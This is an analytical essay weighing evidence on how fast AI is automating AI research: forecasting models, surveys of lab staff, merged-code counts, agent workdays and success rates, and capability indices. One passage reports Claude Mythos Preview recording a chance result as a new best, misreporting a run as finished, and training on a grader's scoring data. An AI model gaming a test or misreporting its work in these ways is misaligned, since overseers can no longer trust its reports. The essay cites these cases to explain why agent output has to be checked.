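Lifland's interview with AXRP came out in August 2026, but he recorded it months earlier, before these revisions. His median for the Automated Coder was then still 2032, and he expected to move it earlier. His medians were 2034 or 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at practically every cognitive task, and 2036 for superintelligence. He gave about a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would arrive in the late 2030s or later.

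He expected the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence to take two years, but thought there was a one in five chance of more than ten. He expected it to go faster if AI learns to do all the coding soon, because that would mean coding didn't take much compute or many new ideas to automate, and the remaining steps would probably need less as well. It could take much longer because companies can't keep expanding their chips and staff at the present rate into the 2030s, so progress will slow if AI hasn't automated research by then.

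### How far to trust it

The most detailed criticism comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Thomas Kwa wrote after spending time with the modellers. He counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds it far too sensitive to the one that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

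Lifland argues that successive doublings of an AI's time horizon should get easier. AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady doubling would never reach infinity. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year one. That seems plausible, but we can't infer from it when the doublings will speed up. It is also unclear what a hundred-year coding task is, or how anyone could check whether an AI had succeeded at one. In December Lifland nevertheless thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of more than a century, while Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. Replacing the time horizon with the coding speedup avoids most of these problems, although researchers have found the speedup hard to measure too.

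Kwa's alternative has eight parameters. It leaves out the time horizon, sets the elasticity between labour and compute at one, and assumes that AI never quite automates all the work and that research speeds up only as Amdahl's law allows. These assumptions are mostly cautious, yet in the median run AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. The dates for automation are thus less fragile than one might expect from the parameter count, at least among people who make similar guesses. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and built the model in about 15 hours. He doubts that anyone could test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The AI Futures Model is hard to test for the same reason.

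His model has no separate parameter for taste, so it provides no check on the later stages. Those stages depend on one number being able to represent taste, and it may not be able to. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, separates strategic taste, such as picking a good problem, from tactical taste, such as designing an experiment that distinguishes between two hypotheses. An AI could be excellent at designing experiments and still choose dull problems. Averaging taste across the staff is also questionable. Kwa suspects that a few top people contribute much more than their weight in the average, because they set the direction for everyone else.

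Measuring taste also requires somebody to decide which choice was right. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. These researchers often disagreed, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agreed. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the contested choices, where exceptional taste would presumably matter most. The P-Zero evaluation instead uses tasks with verifiable answers. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. This goes well beyond writing code quickly, and Halstead took it as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner. It is much less clear whether the result extends to choosing a research programme, where it may take a year to find out if the choice was right.

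A deeper objection to letting taste rise automatically with effective compute is that researchers develop taste by running experiments, and some of it goes out of date as the field moves on to larger models and new methods. If AI has to learn the same way, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of its taste as well as the experiments themselves, so taste would make up for less of the shortage than the model implies. The model omits this effect. It also omits a possible effect in the other direction, since an AI could learn from every experiment the company runs, which no human researcher can do.

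The modellers say that only some of their parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of what happens afterwards. The summer revision supports his view. In earlier versions, each improvement in algorithms took effect at once, but in reality a company has to train a new model before it benefits. Adding these training runs made the later stages somewhat slower, and Halstead now assumes a one in four chance that a similar, unidentified delay makes it impossible to get from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI in under six months.

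## What AI researchers say in interviews and surveys

*AI 2027* and its successor rely on guesses about companies in which AI does most of the research. Interviews can inform these guesses because researchers know from experience what holds a project up. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a company that had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies. The copies had the same skills as the employee but thought 30 times as fast, which gave the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on extra chips.

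Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports researchers' estimates of how quickly a long project from their own past would have gone, and of how soon the company would make several years' worth of normal progress.

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Normal progress and time needed | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
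| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

The median speedup is 3.3 over the shortest period that each researcher considered, which is lower than the formulas suggest. In Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work 30 times as fast make overall progress 4.7 times as fast, even if having 30 copies of each adds nothing. *AI 2027* assumed a multiplier of 25 for a workforce that was just as fast and numerous, and whose members all matched the company's best people. With Greenblatt's constants, that multiplier would make overall progress about 17 times as fast, and only one of the five researchers expected a speedup that large.

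The comparison is rough because the formulas describe speed at one moment, while the researchers were thinking about whole years, in which ideas get harder to find. The sample is also very small, since the interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks these five best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a broader group might have given lower numbers.

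### Why more labour would still wait for chips

Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said jobs were already queuing for chips, so more labour would mostly lengthen the queue. Another could think of many things to improve, such as the model's architecture and the choice of training data, but said testing each change would still require compute.

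The researchers also suggested ways to get more out of the same chips. The copies could watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. They could also avoid subtle bugs, and one researcher counted running a good experiment on a misguided question as such a bug. They could work on prompts and scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks, because improving these takes little compute. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, also takes so little compute that a company runs out of skilled people before it runs out of chips. One researcher would have set most of the copies to work on hard problems and trained the next model on what the copies wrote.

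The researchers disagreed widely about the size of these savings. One thought that experiments without bugs would make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, while two others thought it would go two to five times as fast. The researchers' estimates for individual savings also don't fit their overall estimates well. Researcher 3's lowest figures for four kinds of saving multiply to 400, but they expected overall progress to be 20 times as fast. Researcher 5's figures multiply to about 1.5, but their overall estimate was at least 3. The savings may overlap, and most apply only to the experimental part of a project, but the researchers clearly based their numbers on impressions.

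Researchers report that coding tools help most with small experiments. Writing the code is most of the work in these, so the tools let researchers run many more of them. Large runs benefit less, because researchers have usually fixed the bugs in smaller runs first, and most of the remaining cost is compute. Even with more small experiments, researchers still have to decide which ideas to pursue and check which results are real.

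### Deciding what to try

The interviewees disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already do it very well and that noisy results limit even the best judge. On this view, studying past experiments gives only limited guidance about the next ones.

Another researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value. If so, a company could learn much faster from the same chips by running more experiments like those, but only if somebody could recognise them in advance, which the sceptic doubted. AI might be better at this because it could read the entire research literature. One interviewee expected AI to help somewhat with the search for new architectures at first, and to bring larger speedups once it matched people at planning research.

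In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about the strengths and limitations of Claude Mythos Preview. They reported that it was weaker than a fairly junior colleague in areas including taste, checking its own work, understanding the organisation's priorities and managing a vague task for a week. One of the 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents. Newer models have probably closed part of this gap, since Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste in P-Zero's preliminary results.

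### Finding out what worked

A coding agent can prepare an experiment in minutes, but the researcher still has to wait for the run, and the results of a small run can differ from what works at full size. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

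Running more small experiments can shift the bottleneck to the large runs needed to check their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tries 100 ideas a month in small runs. Ten look promising, five because they are real improvements and five by luck. The team has enough compute for ten large runs, so it can check them all. If AI lets it try 1,000 ideas, about 100 will look promising, half of them by luck, but the team can still check only ten. It benefits from being able to choose the ten that did best in the small runs, but luck probably helped those ten more than the others, and 90 promising ideas remain unchecked.

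AI can also introduce false results. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview finished speeding up a piece of code, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it noted a stable median of about 7.58. The recorded time was about two standard deviations below the median, and in 160 runs of the same code, three or four should be that fast by chance. Anyone who accepted the record would have credited the model with a small improvement that didn't exist.

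In another session, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished, but the user noticed that something was wrong. During one of Anthropic's automated research tests, the model found the data that the grader would use for scoring and trained its forecasting model on them. These were selected failures of a single model, so they don't show how often such failures occur, and later models may do better. They do show why researchers have to check what an agent reports. More AI labour can help with checking, but Anthropic's staff had listed checking among the model's weaknesses.

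Claims about AI's own contribution to research have the same problem. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it mostly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

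### Estimates of the current multiplier

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Lifland asked a few researchers by what factor AI assistance was currently speeding up algorithmic progress. The five answers were about 1.05 to 1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The lowest came from someone who had left frontier research, and the others came from people still working at frontier companies.

Lifland thought the median answer of 1.2 was too high. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between labour and overall progress. A respondent whose team works 1.2 times as fast might well answer 1.2, but with Greenblatt's labour exponent, that speedup would make algorithmic progress only 1.1 times as fast.

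The *AI 2027* website gave an even lower figure, 1.05 for December 2024. The difference was partly due to the baseline, since the survey asked respondents to compare against having no AI from after 2022, while the website's baseline also included AI from 2023. But Lifland also gave weight to his group's own views, and called the early numbers rough best guesses. One critic, who thought the true speedup was nearer 2, worried that cutting a reported 20% gain to 5% could hide an important signal. That worry seems fair, because a correction chosen after seeing the answers can make almost any survey match a forecast. Lifland said he would correct less if respondents explained how they had estimated faster progress from faster labour.

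A year later, estimates from within one company differed by much more. In February 2026, sixteen Anthropic employees estimated their productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. In the same month, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. If he meant overall progress, Greenblatt's constants would imply a researcher uplift of about 1.45 to 1.6. If the staff's median uplift of 2 were accurate, the overall speedup by the same constants would be 31%, which is still higher than Amodei's estimate.

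In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration. In this scenario, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If training compute grew at its old rate, a threefold overall speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 12 on Greenblatt's constants.

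The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of the acceleration rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought success at day-long research tasks would change their forecasts much, since many already expected it by 2027. But when the experts imagined a panel agreeing that AI could replace human researchers, they thought the acceleration was more likely than not.

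METR calls these results only suggestive. Some of the 18 participants seem to have interpreted the questions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached that score by the time the institute published the forecast.

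### What "4x" could mean

The best-known self-reported estimate is a fourfold productivity uplift, published in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Technical staff compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without any AI. Their answers varied widely, and the fourfold figure is the geometric mean. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

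Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's own experience of the model, but it put the speedup in overall progress below 2. If the researcher uplift really was 4, the overall speedup could be close to 2 or above it. Greenblatt's formula gives 1.75, while Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would already double the pace.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe in an uplift of 4, his median time until an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. He thought an uplift that high was very unlikely, and his own guess was 1.55. He believed that reasonably informed people at Anthropic who had thought about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

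The staff were probably estimating how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. Anthropic's discussion of the result refers to uplift "on individual tasks", and METR also suspects that people answer the company's surveys this way. METR shows how such an answer could easily reach 4. In its example, somebody spends 10% of the week building a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else. The week's work would then take 3.9 times as long without AI, even if the website hardly matters.

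METR's survey found median gains of threefold in speed and 1.4-fold to twofold in value, which allows a rough conversion between the two. If the same proportion holds on a logarithmic scale, a fourfold speedup would increase value by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4. The next table compares this conversion with two others, using Greenblatt's constants. Its headcount row uses the exponent of 0.7 that he and Lifland chose for companies with fewer than 4,000 employees.

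| What "4x" means | Researcher uplift | Overall progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, everyone would have to do all their work 4 times as fast | 4 | 1.75 |
| Without AI, the company would need 4 times as many people | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Without AI, current tasks would take 4 times as long | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Greenblatt's guess falls near the lower end of the bottom row, so it is compatible with the survey if people answered a question about speed. Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the observed uplift also makes more sense if the observed figure was too high. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic later released more about the survey alongside Claude Opus 4.7.

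Asking about value instead of speed removes only part of the problem, because people may also misjudge value. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two other reports. A fifth respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or output rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

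METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by about 40 percentage points, may have made the employees' estimates more accurate or too cautious. Selection may also have affected the results, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

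### Questions that favour an answer

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises that survey. Sixteen people estimated the chance that, with three months of modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so it could mean 1% or 49%. On the form, Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs on whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

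Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the people whose answers implied low risk, and then reported that nobody believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

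Even with better wording, this survey would not have measured speed. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Such an AI could not replace a researcher, but it might accelerate progress enormously. Conversely, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as getting "20-40% more done in the same time", which describe output but not how much of it mattered to research.

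Self-reports are more informative about changes over time, if people answer the same question in the same way. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey put their gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold a year later. But they gave all three estimates at once, and relied on memory for 2025. The 2025 figure is also close to the gain that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was slowing them down. The reported increase is some evidence that AI had become more useful, but it doesn't establish how useful AI was at either date.

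Researchers can describe their own work in detail, including which parts AI doesn't speed up, but they can't see how fast their company would progress without AI. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may have a better view of what a team's work is worth. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. Either group could give a better estimate of researcher uplift. Turning that estimate into a multiplier would still require the labour exponent, which surveys of individual productivity don't measure.

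## Counts of code, agent work and experiments inside AI companies

Company records avoid some problems with surveys, because nobody has to remember how much code they wrote in 2024 or imagine doing their job without AI. But companies record code, agent activity and experiments, so somebody still has to estimate the research value of what was recorded.

The best-known count comes from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Output per person stayed flat during those four years. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, but does not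 say by how much.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out the uplift behind this figure. A coding speedup of 8 is compatible with an uplift anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5, depending on the elasticity σ between code and other work, so Kwa starts instead from M, the amount of code people produce as a multiple of what they produced before AI. M is the coding speedup multiplied by the factor by which hours spent coding changed. The more extra code is worth to a researcher, the more hours she will spend on it if she divides her time sensibly, so M depends on the value of code as well as the speed of writing it.

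Under the CES formula, the relation is

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where g is the coding speedup and U is researcher uplift. If coding took half of people's time before AI, an M of 8 gives the following results.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
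| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With a low elasticity (σ), researchers would move away from coding. To have produced eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make them extremely fast at it, which would also free a lot of time for other work. With a high elasticity, they would code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup would explain the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel when M is near 7.4, so the estimate's stability is partly luck. If M were 4.4, the uplift would vary from 1.97 to 2.23 as σ fell from 2 to 0.5.

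The count is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If extra code were useless without more of the other work, a researcher who used to code half the time would never want more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks that the coding speedup is below 23 and that people still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. But someone convinced that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need. Records of how staff spend their time would help settle this.

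The share of the job that coding used to take affects the uplift much more than σ does here. At σ = 1 the uplift is M^β, where β is that share, so the uplift is 2.83 if coding took half the job and 2 if it took a third.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa's calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable and equally easy to speed up. In a second version, he separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code and assumes that the AI speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two. To produce eight times as many lines, they would need to write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Low-stakes code would then make up about three quarters of the new lines, and the uplift would be 2.49. When Kwa varies the share of low-stakes code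 from 90% to 30%, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without it. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code of the old kind. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

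Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer Claude models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. This is a good argument about the models, but people may also have changed how they use them. People who read every line have a reason to ask for shorter code, and Kwa points out that they may stop reading it once AI produces enough. Anthropic could test whether its code has become wordier by having an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much each shrinks.

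Even concise code may contribute little to research. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but Anthropic had been putting off this kind of cleanup, and it probably did little to improve the next model. Anthropic also sells software, and the count treats a line of product code the same as a line of training code. Because the count covers only merged code, it can miss scripts that researchers use once and throw away.

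The inference also depends on people dividing their time in the way that is best for research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes a researcher five times as fast at coding, and that σ is 1. The best split is still to spend half her time on code, which would give her five times as much code and an uplift of 2.24. If she instead spends 80% of her time coding because she enjoys working with agents, she produces eight times as much code but does 40% as much of everything else. Her uplift is then the square root of 8 × 0.4, or 1.79, although Kwa's formula would give 2.83. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to overproduce, but convenience and company policy can also lead people to write too much code.

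The figure of 8 is also a mean across contributors, so a few heavy users of agents could account for much of it. If a tenth of the staff produced 62 times as much code as before and everybody else produced twice as much, the mean would still be 8. Taking the square root for each person separately gives an average uplift of 2.06, compared with 2.83 from taking the square root of the mean.

Open-source software offers a rough test of the method. GitHub developers studied by Demirer and colleagues wrote about 17 times as many lines of code after adopting AI tools. If coding had taken 20% to 40% of their time before, the formula would give an uplift of 1.8 to 3.1, but they made only 1.3 times as many releases. Each release may have contained more, and research may not resemble software publishing. Still, people can clearly write far more code without finishing much more work.

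Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks a value below 2 is unlikely. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for example, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The next table gives the uplift at σ = 1 for three amounts of useful code.

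| Useful code, compared with before AI | Coding was 30% of the job | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (no correction) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| 4.4 times (Kwa's verbosity correction) | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.82 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's example) | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

Rush's example with a coding share of 50% is very close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic, which he made without using this count. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, since he assumes that AI helps only with code. An uplift between about 1.5 and 2.5 seems reasonable on this evidence, with no strong reason to prefer either end. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, that would make algorithmic progress between 1.25 and 1.66 times as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, because he attributes a third of it to growth in training compute.

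### Agent workdays and spending

OpenAI has published two studies of activity in its own research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026), the September study, measures how long coding agents run. Before June 2026, their total running time was less than the time people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

The number is less dramatic than it sounds, because agents can run around the clock. Three eight-hour workdays are 24 hours, so the ratio amounts to roughly one agent per researcher running continuously on working days. Running time also doesn't measure how much the agents achieve. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes, and a new model that does the same work twice as fast would halve the count.

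If an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much labour as its staff supply alone. With the exponent of 0.7 that Greenblatt and Lifland used for extra staff, this would give an uplift of about 2.7.

Spending has grown even faster than running time. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was only a modest user. By mid-August, the median was above $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported daily bills of up to $23,000 in November. The gap between the median and the heaviest users makes the earlier worry about averages more serious, at least if Anthropic's staff vary in their use as much as OpenAI's.

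Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated the growth rate from these valuations. Monthly doubling means a 64-fold increase in six months, broadly in line with the hundredfold growth in agents' share of research compute that OpenAI reported in July. This growth is good evidence that researchers find agents worth using. But researchers don't necessarily pay for the agents themselves, and a task that costs $600 at outside prices could be worth $60 or $60,000 to the company.

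Anthropic publishes a different measure, how much of its research and development AI does. *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*, an article by Yang Chen for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the results for August 2026. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running at once.

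If the work that Claude led had taken no human time, and AI had helped with nothing else, the uplift under Amdahl's law would be 1.35. This figure is too high in one respect, because supervision takes time, and too low in another, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. The increase since February is more informative than the level. In six months, people handed over a large share of work that they had previously directed much more closely.

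### Which tasks agents can finish

Success rates are a little better as a measure of useful work, because they exclude the hours agents waste. For its September study, OpenAI had an AI system examine researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Agents generally succeeded more often between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

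The November study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These are large gains in seven months. They also give context for OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that finishes about a third of full-day tasks without help can be very useful, but someone has to check its work to find out which tasks it finished.

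Success rates differ even more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs trained models. Agents therefore still lag badly in some engineering, as well as in judgement. Inference code affects research directly, because reinforcement learning and evaluations both require running models a great deal.

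To see how much the weaker category matters, suppose a researcher has one three-hour monitoring task and one three-hour inference code task. She spends 15 minutes instructing and checking the agent on each, and does the whole task herself if it fails. On average, monitoring takes her about 53 minutes and inference code two and a half hours, so six hours of work take her almost three and a half. If agents never failed at monitoring, she would save another 38 minutes. Raising their success rate on inference code from 25% to 50% would save her 45. The example is too pessimistic about failures, since a person can often rescue a half-finished attempt, but failures that nobody notices would waste much more time.

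These rates are also hard to compare over time or between companies. Researchers give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. OpenAI's September analysis also left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the most exploratory research. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty in its own way and uses Claude as the judge, so its higher rate doesn't mean its agents were ahead of OpenAI's.

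Planning is harder to assess, because the amount of text agents produce is a poor measure of it. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. OpenAI sorted its agents' text into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is better evidence about who does the planning.

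Anthropic has tested a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, and Opus 4.5's in 51%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment she is in. If the two kinds were equally common, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would have the better idea 42% of the time, so she could use its advice but shouldn't follow it automatically.

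Some benefits of agents appear as a fall in activity. OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. Researchers get help sooner, and the people who used to provide it can work on something else, but counts of code don't capture either gain.

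### More experiments on limited chips

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This sounds closer to progress than lines of code, but someone has to find the compute for the extra runs. As a matter of arithmetic,

experiments per researcher = compute per researcher × share of it put to use / compute per experiment

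The number of experiments each researcher runs could rise because of more chips, busier chips or smaller runs. For example, if a researcher's compute doubles and she runs three times as many experiments, with the chips no busier than before, her average run must use a third less compute. OpenAI notes that the increase in experiments coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025.

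More chips would speed up research whether or not AI wrote the code. Keeping existing chips busier, however, is a gain from AI assistance, and the high success rate on monitoring makes it plausible. An agent that notices at 3 a.m. that a run has crashed can restart it, so the chips don't sit idle until morning. But there is little left to gain once the chips are busy nearly all the time.

The value of smaller experiments is harder to judge because their results may not hold up at full scale. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model could reach with correct answers. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about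 $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A count of experiments could also overstate how much researchers learn. The 160 or so runs in which Mythos Preview mostly retested identical code could count as 160 experiments. A researcher who used to think for a day and run one decisive test might now run twenty mediocre ones and possibly learn less.

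An unplanned interruption at OpenAI gives some evidence that compute was scarcer there than experiments ready to run. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to high-security environments. In the following week, compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the loss. If researchers had been short of experiments, many of the freed chips would have stood idle. The replacement runs were presumably less valuable than the ones they replaced, or researchers would have run them first.

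This fits the view of the researcher who told interviewers that more labour would mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Anthropic similarly says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Activity counts include everything people start, so to connect them with progress, a company would also have to report how many of the resulting improvements survived testing at full scale and how much each improved the final model. OpenAI's November study lists lines of code and experiments as research outputs alongside the company's capability index, but only the index measures the models themselves.

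## Measured changes in the pace of AI progress

The estimates so far convert code, agents or working time into progress, using exponents and shares that nobody knows well. A company can avoid this conversion by measuring the capability of its successive models and checking whether it is rising faster than before. Any change in pace includes the effects of extra chips and staff as well as AI assistance. This method also requires a scale on which a point represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

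### How the index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models get almost everything wrong and strong ones get almost everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A statistical fit finds the capability and difficulty values that best match all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If a 2023 model and a 2026 model have no test in common, models from the years between can link them.

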